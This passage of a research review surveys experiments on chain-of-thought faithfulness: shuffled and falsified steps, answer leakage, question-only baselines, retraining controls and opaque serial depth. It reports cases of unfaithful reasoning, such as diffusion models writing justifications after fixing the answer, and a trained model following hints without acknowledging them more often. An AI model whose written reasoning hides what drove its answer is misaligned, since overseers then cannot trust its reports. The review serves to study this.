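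Gap recovery becomes unstable when the gap is small. On medical questions, another pairing scored 92.4% with all words shuffled and 93.0% with sentences shuffled, a gap of nine questions out of 1,500. Two-word blocks recovered 0.83 of that gap, or seven to eight questions. Difficult mathematics gives a wider gap and requires more of the original word order. In one Gemma pairing, accuracy was 28.3% with shuffled words, 43.7% with three-word blocks and 79.7% with shuffled sentences, so three-word blocks recovered 30% of the gap. Half the pairings needed five-word blocks to recover half the gap on this benchmark.

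Wang and Wei ran two controls to test other explanations of the main result. To test whether the words of a chain help only by bringing up the right topic, they replaced the chains with Wikipedia passages of similar topic and length, and the gain almost disappeared. To test whether language models simply cope well with shuffled text, they shuffled the question instead of the chain, and the models needed much longer blocks to recover the same share of the gap. This may be partly because a question usually states each fact once, while a chain repeats its main points.

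Wang and Wei conclude that a fixed chain helps mainly through its words and short combinations of them. To find where in the network the short combinations take effect, they ran a model on a fully shuffled chain and replaced its internal activations with those from a run on three-word blocks. This restored most of the difference in the model's preference for the right answer when done in the early and middle layers, but had much less effect in later layers.

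The Wikipedia control also suggests a limit to their conclusion. A Wikipedia article shares a chain's topic but contains none of the work on the question, such as a calculated value or a reason to reject an option. The words of a shuffled chain may help because a model chose them in another run, while reasoning in order.

### Conflicting results on sentence order

Some models appear far more sensitive to sentence order than others. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) shuffled the sentences in the same reasoning chains they used to test the removal of single steps. GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 0.1% of film reviews and 2.5% of school mathematics problems, while o4-mini changed its answer on 91% and 84%.

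The figures for o4-mini are doubtful for the same reason as its step-necessity scores: random guessing would change only about half of the answers on film reviews. Nemotron-Ultra changed 91% of its mathematics answers after the steps were shuffled, but it also changed 89% after a single sentence was removed, so its answers may have been unstable under any disturbance.

In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in a chain of reasoning depends on the order of the steps. Some systems generate several solutions and choose the one with the highest confidence score, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the text. Kim and Kim had three small models write ten solutions per question, then shuffled the steps of each solution before calculating the scores. If the scores reflected the logic connecting the steps, shuffling should have led to worse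 choices.

The accuracy of the chosen solutions fell by only about half a point on average across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though individual results ranged from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 6.5. The test also has little power where most of a model's ten solutions are right, because almost any choice is then correct. Still, keeping the steps in order when calculating these scores showed no consistent benefit.

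### Writing a chain

In the price example, the shuffled lines still contain 19, 49 and 54 because the model had already done the additions when the experimenter moved the lines. Even if a model can still extract the answer from the shuffled lines, this doesn't show whether the model had to produce 19 before 49 when writing them. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* suggests that models might be able to write steps in parallel, but acknowledges that it tested only how models extract answers.

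The design of current language models gives a reason to expect that the order in which they write reasoning steps matters. A standard transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upward within a pass. The model can return a result from the top layers to the bottom layers only by writing it down and reading it in the next pass. If a calculation has too many successive steps for one pass, the model must therefore write intermediate results before the steps that use them.

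Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest sequence of basic operations a model can perform between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper limit on this depth of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, or 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the limit for one pass, but every token the model writes starts another pass.

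The argument applies only to problems that need more successive steps than one pass can provide. The limit is also an upper bound, so it does not show how much of this depth a model can use.

The argument also depends on architecture, because a model that carries uninterpretable internal states from one token to the next could do long calculations without writing them down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a related measure for tracking such changes in design. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, responding to concerns about the Astra model, said the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

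### Making the answer come first

An experimenter can test the effect of writing order by asking a model for its answer before its reasoning. A model that writes from left to right must then answer before writing any steps. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 67% of its accuracy when it had to answer first. The model then answered about 23% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly.

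They also tested diffusion language models, which start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many rounds, in any order. Such a model can fill in the answer after the reasoning, even when the answer comes first in the text. LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, lost at most 14% of its accuracy when the prompt asked for the answer first. Dream, which was converted from a left-to-right model, lost as much as 46%.

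LLaDA normally fills in the positions it is most confident about first, which often delays a difficult answer. It settled the answer after about 10 of 256 rounds on problems that required only adding three numbers, and after about 203 rounds on the hardest formulas. When the researchers forced LLaDA to fill in the text from left to right, it settled the answer within about 13 rounds at every level of difficulty. LLaDA solved only one of the hardest problems, even though it settled their answers late.

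A diffusion model can also settle on its answer before it finishes the reasoning, even when the reasoning comes first in the output. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded when each token became final. On competition mathematics, with 512 positions to fill, LLaDA fixed its answer before at least half of the reasoning in 74% of responses, although the answer appeared at the end. In those responses, the model wrote much of the apparent argument for its answer when it could no longer change that answer.

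The researchers then tested whether this timing affects accuracy. They gave three diffusion models 640 multiple-choice arithmetic questions and reserved one position for the answer. In one condition, they prevented the model from filling that position until about halfway through the process. In the control condition, they delayed a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have fixed at about the same time as the answer.

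| Model | Accuracy with a reasoning token delayed | Accuracy with the answer delayed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped more in all three models, which is direct evidence that the order of writing affected whether the answer was right. The effect may be a different size in ordinary responses, because reserving a position for the answer made the models fix the answer unusually early.

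These experiments move the answer relative to the reasoning, but they don't show whether the steps themselves have to come in order. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion models filling in tokens in a flexible order with the same models restricted to writing left to right. Flexible order was often as good or better with one attempt per problem, but left-to-right order solved more problems when the models had many attempts. After 1,024 attempts at each problem in a programming benchmark, 21.3% of the problems were solved only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in flexible order.

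Ni and colleagues found that when a model can fill in words in any order, it tends to postpone words such as "therefore" and "since", which come where an argument could go in several directions. When it returns to such a word, it has already written what follows, so the word has to fit that text. A model writing from left to right has to choose a direction at that point, so different attempts explore different solutions.

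### Learning from shuffled chains

A model learns how to write from its training examples, so shuffling the steps in those examples should cause some of the same problems as writing out of order. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 long chains of thought that led to correct answers. They also made versions of this training set with a third, two thirds or all of the steps in the chains shuffled, but kept the written solution after each chain in order.

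| Training chains | Average over four mathematics benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 16.7% |
| Steps in order | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% | 33.3% |
| Two thirds shuffled | 57.2% | 26.7% |
| All shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |

Training on ordered chains raised the average by 12 points, and shuffling all the steps removed about five sixths of that gain. (The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7%, which would mean that fully shuffled training slightly lowered the average, but its four scores average 54.2%.) False content did less damage than shuffling, as a model trained on chains in which half the digits were random still averaged 64.2%.

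The models trained on shuffled steps wrote long chains full of phrases typical of careful reasoning, but the steps no longer followed from one another. More than 92% of responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The chains also referred to calculations and cases that the model had never written. The models had learned to write individually plausible steps without first writing the work those steps depended on.

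In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) appear to find the opposite. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems, in which a program can check whether every step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly. They also shuffled differently, replacing the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences in each training chain with one block of the same tokens in random order and leaving the remaining sentences intact.

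The models trained on problems requiring up to 15 operations. The table gives their accuracy at that limit and on longer problems.

| Training chains | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
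| All scrambled | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| No chain | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

With 10% of the sentences scrambled, the model was about as accurate as one trained on valid chains, yet none of the chains it wrote passed the check. The training made this failure almost automatic, because the model learned to begin with a scrambled block, which the program cannot parse, and one such block makes an otherwise well-formed chain fail. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a chain can help a model without being a valid derivation, but they do not claim that the models did no useful reasoning.

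The conflict with Li and colleagues is smaller than it seems. In both studies, light shuffling did limited damage and heavy shuffling did a lot. The scrambled block also stayed at the start of the chain, so the readable steps still came after the results they used. In one five-step example, scrambling the first 30% jumbles the first two sentences but keeps their results, 18 and 21, which the three intact sentences then use. The jumbled text is not a valid argument, but the model may still use it as working memory.

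Li and colleagues moved whole steps around the chain, so a calculation could come before the results it needed. As the block grows, the model has to produce more of the later results without a readable sequence of steps leading up to them, which may explain why accuracy falls. A model that reads a shuffled chain does not have this problem, because the chain gives it all the results before it answers.

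### When disorder in training does no harm

Some steps can be reordered without breaking a dependency. If a solution adds the price of the apples to the price of the pears, it can find either price first. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) added training examples with reordered steps to ordinary chains for logic problems. For one Llama model, this raised average accuracy by about 2 points on problems with their conditions in the usual order and by nearly 3 points on problems with the conditions shuffled. Li and colleagues instead replaced the ordered chains with shuffled ones.

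A model can also do well after training on reasoning chains unrelated to their problems. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained a model to find paths through mazes, but paired each maze with the search record of a different one. On mazes of the type used in training, this model found a correct path 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a model trained on the right records. None of the search records this model produced with its correct paths was valid.

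Puduppully and colleagues tried the same swap with their word problems. The model trained on swapped chains answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly, compared with 88% for a model trained without any chains, so the swapped chains slightly hurt accuracy. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that damaged chains helped; the model must also be more accurate than one trained without chains. Chains with 30% of their sentences scrambled did help on problems with 15 operations, where the model trained on them answered 75% correctly, compared with 25% for the model trained without chains.

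### Rewarding dependence on order

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses step shuffling as a training signal. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct answer, whether or not the answer depends on the chain of thought. Their method gives a higher reward to correct responses whose answer becomes less probable when the steps are shuffled.

The score of a response is

*F* = ℓ(original chain) − average of ℓ(shuffled chains),

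where ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, given the question and the chain. Suppose ℓ is −0.1 with the original chain and −0.4 and −0.6 with two shuffled versions. The score is −0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.4. The researchers used two shuffles per chain and normally required a Kendall's tau of at most 0.3, so that most shuffles disturbed the order substantially.

They compared this reward with rewards based on the older tests, which cut a reasoning chain short or add a mistake to it, using the small model Gemma-3-4B. A model can exploit the older rewards without relying more on its reasoning. Rewarding answers that changed when the chain was cut short produced chains of about 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the ordinary reward. Only 27% of these shorter chains explicitly derived the answer. With the order-based reward, chains averaged 1,762 tokens and 74% derived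 the answer. Accuracy on unfamiliar logic problems and games was 46.8% with the order-based reward and 41.8% with the ordinary one.

When an added hint changed the model's answer, its chain also acknowledged the hint more often, in 34.0% of cases compared with 18.8% under the ordinary reward. But the score does not directly measure whether the trained model relies on its chain, because a frozen copy from before training calculates the probabilities. The reward therefore favors text whose order affects the probabilities that copy calculates.

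The training also had drawbacks. The model refused unanswerable questions less often and followed hints more often, in 21.8% of cases compared with 13.9% under the ordinary reward. When a hint influenced the answer, the model's chains were more likely to mention it, but hints influenced so many more answers that the number of unmentioned influences probably rose. If both hint measures describe the same kind of cases, the model followed a hint without acknowledging it in roughly 14% of cases, up from 11%.

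## Controls for leaked answers, other routes to the answer and unfamiliar input

Suppose a chain of thought ends with "48 ÷ 2 = 24. The answer is 24." An experimenter falsifies an earlier step, and the model still answers 24. The step may never have mattered, or the model may have copied the answer from the last line or solved the problem again from the question. Copying is possible here because of *answer leakage*, which occurs when the altered material still contains the answer or a strong cue to it. If the model's answer does change, it may be because the altered text looks unlike anything in its training data. Experimenters can check for each of these problems.

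### Removing the answer line

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) studied leakage with worked solutions from GSM8K, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24." The study split each solution into thirds and falsified one third at a time, for example by swapping plus and minus or adding 1 to a number. Qwen 2.5-3B then read the solution and gave the final answer. The study repeated the test after removing only the answer line.

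| Part falsified | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Falsifying the last third of the calculation lowered accuracy by 76 points with the answer line in place but by only 4 points without it, so nearly all of the original effect came from that one line. Without the line, falsifying the middle third lowered accuracy slightly more than falsifying the last third. Falsifying the last third would also have changed the number in the answer line, so the model probably read a wrong answer there rather than just losing the right one.

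Garcia found the opposite pattern on 60 synthetic problems whose solutions define the quantities at the start and never state the answer at the end. Falsifying the first third of a solution lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 80% to 3%, while falsifying the last third lowered it only to 70%. In another test on these problems, adding a correct answer line raised accuracy from 17% to 57%, and adding a wrong one lowered it to zero.

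This problem can affect any test that damages one part of a chain and leaves the end in place, such as removing one sentence at a time. Garcia presents his experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but their added-mistake test is less exposed to it because they deleted everything after the mistake, including any answer line.

### Reasoning against the answer line

In a second experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on 300 problems per condition.

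| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Wrong reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The rows show the effect of the answer line. Making it wrong caused a drop of 60 points when the reasoning was correct and 93 points when the reasoning was wrong. The columns show the effect of the reasoning. Making it wrong caused a drop of 5 points when the answer line was correct and 38 points when the answer line was wrong.

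When the answer line was correct, falsifying the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 1.00 to 0.95. An experimenter who tested only this condition might conclude that the model barely used the reasoning. Garcia comes close to this when he puts the effect of the reasoning at 5 points or less, a figure that holds only when the answer line is correct. A model that only read the answer line would score zero whenever that line was wrong. Given correct reasoning, Qwen still resisted the wrong line 40% of the time, so it did use the steps, although the answer line had the larger effect. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. With correct reasoning, its accuracy was 1.00 when the answer line was correct and 0.35 when it was wrong. With false reasoning, the figures were 0.99 and 0.05.

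### Results up to 32 billion parameters

Garcia also gave larger models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. He used two versions of the wrong line, one more emphatic than the other.

| Model | Wording of the wrong line | Followed the wrong line | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Emphatic | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Emphatic | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Standard | 59% | 41% |
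| Qwen3-8B | Emphatic | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | Emphatic | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Standard | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Standard | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Standard | 1% | 94% |

With the standard wording, the share of lines that the Qwen 2.5 models followed fell from 59% to 6% to 1% as model size increased. Factors other than size also mattered. Changing only the wording raised the 7B model's share from 59% to 100%, and the two 14B models given the standard wording differed by 24 points. The larger Qwen 2.5 models could also solve 27% to 30% of the problems from the question alone, compared with at most 10% for the 7B model, which may have helped them reject a wrong line.

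The answer line's effect on which part of a chain seems to matter persisted to a larger model size. Falsifying the last third lowered Qwen 2.5-14B's score by 17 points with the line and 2 without it. Garcia concludes that this effect is gone at 32B, where falsifying any third lowered the score by at most 2 points without the line. But he reports no matching figures for the 32B model with the line, so his conclusion rests mainly on how rarely that model followed wrong answer lines. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode showed the opposite difference, losing nothing with the line and 2.7 points without it, yet Garcia counts this result as support.

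He proposes three prerequisites for any study that falsifies parts of a chain:

1. Accuracy with the chain must be significantly higher than accuracy with the question alone.
2. The experimenter must establish where the chains state their answer. If they always do so in the same place, the test needs a second run without those statements.
3. The experimenter must falsify the beginning, middle and end separately and report all the results.

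### Copying the last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied readout, the stage at which a model turns a finished reasoning text into an answer. Liu tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on GSM8K problems that they had already solved correctly. Each model received its own reasoning text, intact or altered, followed by a marker after which it had to write the answer.

Falsifying every number except the correct answer barely changed accuracy. Qwen stayed at 100%, Llama stayed above 99%, and Gemma fell from 60% to 58%. (Gemma performed poorly in the test format even when its chain was intact.) Falsifying the answer as well reduced all three models' accuracy to nearly zero. These results could mean that the models were unable to use the intermediate steps, or that they could use them but copied the answer instead. Liu designed further conditions to distinguish between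 these two explanations.

| Text the model received | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| All numbers falsified | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Replace: correct steps, but a wrong number wherever the answer stood | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Truncate: correct steps, cut off before the answer first appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Blank: the truncated text plus a closing sentence with no content | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

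When the chain ended in a wrong number, Qwen copied that number 92% of the time and did no better with correct steps than with falsified ones. When Liu removed the number, Qwen's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 39.9%, even though less of the chain remained. With no chain it reached only 10.6%, so it was not simply solving the problem again from the question. Qwen could compute something from the steps, but did not do so when there was a number to copy. The computation it could do was modest, since in about three quarters of the recovered cases a single operation on the last visible number was enough to reach the answer.

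How often the models copied the last number depended on the words around it. Liu tested this by adding a wrong number after the step that gave the correct answer. Qwen copied the wrong number 89% of the time when it followed "the answer is", 45% when it stood alone, and 21% when it followed the word "Note". For Llama, the figures were 88%, 26% and 34%.

Liu also reports that when the models wrote freely, their answers matched the last number in their chains 96% to 97% of the time. That is weaker evidence of copying, because a model that works out its answer and then states it at the end of the chain would produce the same match.

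### Why the studies disagree

Other experiments seem to show that explicit answers matter much less. Wang and Wei removed every sentence that declared an answer, which cut between 3% and 11% of the words in their chains. Accuracy did not change detectably on two of their multiple-choice sets and fell by about half a point on the third. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, masking every occurrence of the correct answer lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME problems by 18 points. But adding the false sentence "Thus answer: 123." to the intact chain had no effect, though it was added three times as often as the true answer appeared.

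| What happened to the answer in the chain | Model | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer line removed | Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% → 96% |
| Every answer declaration removed | A pairing from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families | 84% → no detectable change |
| Every occurrence masked | GPT-OSS-120B | 91% → 73% |
| Chain cut before the first occurrence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% → 40% |
| False answers added, true ones kept | GPT-OSS-120B | 91% → 91% |
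| Final answer line replaced with a wrong one | Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% → 28% |
| Final answer line replaced with a wrong one | Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% → 94% |
| Every occurrence replaced with a wrong number | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% → 8% |

The results in the first four rows are more consistent than they look, because each test removes more than the one before. Taking out "The answer is 24" leaves "48 ÷ 2 = 24" in the text. Masking every occurrence of the answer leaves "48 ÷ 2 =" with a blank, so the model has to do the last calculation itself. One of the AIME chains states its answer, 70, seven times, once as "21+49 = 70". With all seven masked, a model still only needs to add 21 and 49, which may be why GPT-OSS-120B kept most of its accuracy.

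On multiple-choice questions, a chain can support an option without stating that it is the answer, so removing explicit statements of the answer still leaves subtler kinds of leakage. Wang and Wei tested for some of these. Deleting words that the chain shared with the correct option lowered accuracy only slightly. Swapping those words for words from a wrong option lowered it further, but the models chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time. When they cut off progressively more of the end of each chain, accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping at the conclusion, so the useful information seems to be spread throughout their chains.

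The studies disagree mainly about wrong answers, which some models follow and others ignore. Model size explains part of the difference, since the effect declined steadily with size within the Qwen 2.5 family and GPT-OSS-120B held steady. But the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, copied Liu's added wrong number only 9.5% of the time and followed Garcia's wrong line in 59% to 100% of cases. The format probably accounts for much of that gap. Liu left the step with the correct answer in place and put the wrong number after it, while Garcia replaced the answer line, so only the wrong number was labeled as the answer. The false sentences in the AIME chains also appeared beside true ones, and 123 was an arbitrary number used for every problem, whereas Garcia's wrong answers were close to the right ones.

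The position of the answer also matters. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the chain to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time instead of 59%. In the AIME chains, false answers began to lower accuracy, from 90.9% to 86.3%, once the lines were in random order and a false sentence could come last. But position cannot be the whole explanation. With three false sentences for every true answer, the last answer in a shuffled chain would be false about three times in four, yet GPT-OSS-120B lost less than 5 points.

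The evidence is cleanest for the effect of model size, because Garcia compared three models from one family on the same problems with the same wording. But among models with 7 billion parameters, changing the wording or the position of the wrong answer shifted the result by 41 and 57 points. None of these studies replaced every statement of the answer in a very large model's chain with a plausible wrong number, which would be the most direct test of whether the largest models also copy.

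### Answering without the chain

A model may also keep its answer because it never needed the chain. The *question-only baseline*, its accuracy when it sees the question without the reasoning text, limits how much damage a test can reveal. On medical exam questions, one of Wang and Wei's pairings scored 93.1% with the chain and 86.4% without it. An alteration that made the chain useless would therefore lower accuracy by only about 7 points, and a score of 88% on the altered chain would mean that most of the chain's benefit was lost.

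The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. On Garcia's 60 synthetic problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 18% with the chain and 8% without it. With so few problems, that difference could be due to chance, and Garcia treats this model's results on them as only descriptive.

The baseline is useful only if the model answers in the same way with and without the chain. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* compared forced-answer mode, in which the prompt ended with words such as "Thus, the answer is", with a free mode in which the model could reason first:

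| Model and task | With the chain, forced | No chain, free | No chain, forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, AIME | 88.67% | 46.33% | 0.00% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, AIME | 78.00% | 28.33% | 0.00% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.33% | 7.00% | 4.00% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, programming | 55.91% | 49.01% | 7.64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, graduate-level science | 78.79% | 67.17% | 46.97% |

With no reasoning chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.33% of the AIME problems when it was free to reason and none when it had to answer immediately. If it were given a damaged chain and allowed to write freely, it could therefore score 46% by ignoring the chain and starting again, so that score would not show that half of the chain's useful information had survived. For OLMo on programming problems, free reasoning recovered almost all of the accuracy that the chain provided.

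Forced-answer mode closes this route on AIME but not on the science questions, where DeepSeek-V3.1 still got 47% right without a chain, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. The question-only baseline is therefore still needed alongside it. One way to combine the two is to calculate the share of the chain's benefit that remains after the chain is altered. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME, the chain raised forced accuracy from 4.0% to 91.3%, and masking the answer lowered it to 73.3%. The masked chain kept (73.3 − 4.0) / (91.3 − 4.0), or about 79%, of the benefit.

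Forced-answer mode isolates readout, so it does not show whether the model needed the steps when it wrote the chain. To test that, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions and stopped it after each step to ask for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% at the end. If the model had its answers before it began writing, it could have given most of the correct ones after the first step.

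### Retraining on the altered input

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the test input and the inputs a model learned from, and it can change the model's answers by itself. The problem first became prominent in research on importance maps, which score each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a classification. Researchers tested these maps by blanking out the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. Hooker and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy might fall because the blanked images looked unlike the training images, not because information was lost.

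Their solution is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The experimenter blanks the highest-scoring pixels in both the training and test images, trains a new model on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The experimenter then compares this accuracy with that of a model trained after random blanking. Because the new model was trained on images with blanked pixels, such images are no longer unfamiliar input when it is tested. If its accuracy still falls, the blanked pixels carried information that the model could not get from the remaining ones.

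Hooker and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the retrained models lost no accuracy until 75% of the features were gone. Steady accuracy can also mean that the removed features were redundant, so the researchers repeated the measurement at several levels of removal and looked for where accuracy began to drop.

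Retraining has a serious drawback as a test of explanations. *GANMEX (2020)* points out that ROAR measures a series of newly trained models, so its results reflect the dataset more than the model that gave the explanation. If a network trained on shuffled photographs can still recognize dogs, the task does not require the dog's outline, but the original network may still have used it. Pretraining RoBERTa on shuffled sentences had the same limitation. Routinely retraining large language models is also infeasible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests of its kind, but notes that researchers have used it only at small scale because every measurement requires training a model from scratch.

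Retraining can introduce its own leakage. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) recount in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* that a later study, ROAD, showed that the shape of the blanked area can reveal the class. For example, if the experimenter blanks all the pixels of a bird, the retrained model can learn to recognize the bird-shaped hole.

### Keeping altered input familiar

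Experiments on text raise the same concern. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers usually delete words or replace them with a fixed filler, which produces text unlike the model's training data. It argues that altered inputs should be ones that could plausibly have appeared in training. By that standard, a fluent but false reasoning step is better than a gap or a row of mask symbols, and swapping two events in a video is better than shuffling all its frames. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) adds that many common measures of faithfulness include no check on whether the altered inputs are still familiar to the model.

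When a test can't avoid making the input unfamiliar, a matched control can show how much of the effect the unfamiliarity causes, as the grid overlay does for shuffled images. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev used such a control to test six systems that flag unusual events in surveillance video. They described each video as a network of people, actions and outcomes, and used a generative model to rebuild the system's input without the parts that led to an outcome. As the control, they removed the same number of parts at random. Both removals disturbed the input by about the same amount, but removing the parts that led to the outcome changed all six systems' scores far more, which unfamiliar input alone would not explain.

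A control can itself impair a model's answers, as Garcia found when he removed the answer lines. For some models he replaced the line with the placeholder "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign before its answer in 94 of 100 cases, and its accuracy on otherwise intact solutions was 6%. Falsifying the last third of the solution raised accuracy to 16%, apparently because that also disturbed the placeholder. A reader who saw only these two figures might have concluded that false steps improve accuracy.

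A more neutral sentence, "The calculation above gives the result," raised Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy back to 27%, still far below its 61% with the answer line. Garcia therefore based his main 7B comparison on the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. On these, falsifying the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by about 11 without it. This comparison is fairer, although the model's own answers determined which problems it included.

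The original format also affected accuracy. Phi-3-mini scored 34% when the solution and answer line were both correct, 41% with the first placeholder and 90% with the second. The minus signs also affect the result that Qwen 2.5-7B followed an emphatic wrong line every time, because that figure ignores the sign of the answer. If the sign has to match, the figure drops to 30%, although the model never gave the correct answer under either rule. Running each placeholder on intact chains and reading some of the raw answers would reveal most problems of this kind.

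### When the test changes the process

Even a fluent, well-matched alteration can mislead researchers if the model detects it and changes how it works. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on sums of two three-digit numbers. In its chain of thought for 111 + 435, the model first adds 400 to get 511 and then writes "511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed the 511 in the second calculation to 611. If the model relied on that number, it should have written 641.

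The model followed the altered number in only 21.1% of cases, which suggests that it usually got the result without using the step. But the alteration itself might have caused this by making the model take the information from elsewhere. To test this, the researchers controlled the model's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. They recorded these patterns while the model worked through 20 other, unaltered sums, then imposed them on the runs with the false number.

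| Attention patterns | Followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered sums | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from altered sums | 14.7% |

The last row controls for the effect of fixing the patterns at all. It gave about the same result as leaving them free, so the rise to 73.3% came from the content of the normal patterns. The model apparently relies on this step much more in ordinary use than when someone has tampered with it, which the usual test would not have shown.

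Altering the number's internal representation at different layers supports the same conclusion. The model mostly gave the altered result when the researchers made the change in the middle layers, but mostly kept the original result when they made it in the earliest or latest layers. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then adjusts, but that it can no longer do so if the change is made later.

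There are three reasons to be cautious about the 73.3%. Imposing attention patterns from other sums is an unusual intervention, and it may prevent the model from correcting an error it would normally correct. The effect was also weaker for most other steps. Finally, three-digit addition is easy enough that the model may be able to answer without any steps, which would give it a second route to switch to. A model may have no such route on problems it can solve only by writing out the steps.

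Experimenters who have access only to a model's text cannot hold its attention patterns fixed, but they can let the model continue and check whether the continuation mentions the change. Kang and colleagues read 60 continuations themselves. GPT-OSS-20B explicitly corrected the false number in 44 of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in only two. When corrections are that common, the test mostly measures how the model handles errors.

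### Checklist

- Find every place where the altered text still states the answer or gives a strong cue to it, then run the test both with and without those passages.
- Measure accuracy with the question alone, in the same answering mode as the main test. If the chain, image or video adds little, choose harder items.
- State whether the model had to answer at once or could keep reasoning.
- Alter the beginning, middle and end separately.
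- Include a control alteration of similar size that leaves the claimed structure intact.
- Try every placeholder and editing tool on undamaged material first, and read a sample of the raw answers.
- Let the model continue in some trials, and count how often it points out or repairs the alteration.

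## What an unchanged or a changed answer shows

Even in a well-controlled experiment, an answer can stay the same after the model loses a reasoning step it used, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the step's content. To separate these cases, it helps to ask whether the step was necessary for the answer and whether it was sufficient to produce it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) expressed both questions as probabilities. Let *S* be a chain of thought that leads to the correct answer *y*, and let *A*(*S*) be the model's answer when given *S*. To test one step, the experimenter replaces it with a false version and has the model write the steps after it, producing an altered chain *S*′. Let *R* be a chain that led to a wrong answer, or no chain at all.

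- The *probability of sufficiency*, P(*A*(*S*) = *y* | *A*(*R*) ≠ *y*), is the chance that supplying *S* would turn a wrong answer into the right one.
- The *probability of necessity*, P(*A*(*S*′) ≠ *y* | *A*(*S*) = *y*), is the chance that falsifying the step would turn a right answer into a wrong one.
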